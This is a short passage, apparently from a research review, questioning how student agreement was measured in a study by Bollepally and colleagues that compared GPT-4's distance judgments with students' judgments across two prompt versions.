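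The agreement among the students is also hard to interpret. Bollepally and colleagues measured it by splitting the students into two groups and correlating the groups' distances. The correlations were 0.95 to 1.00 in the study with the original prompt but 0.75 to 0.85 in the study with the revised one, although only the models' instructions had changed. In the second study, GPT-4's correlations with the students ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 across the categories, so it was sometimes as close to the students as they were to one another.
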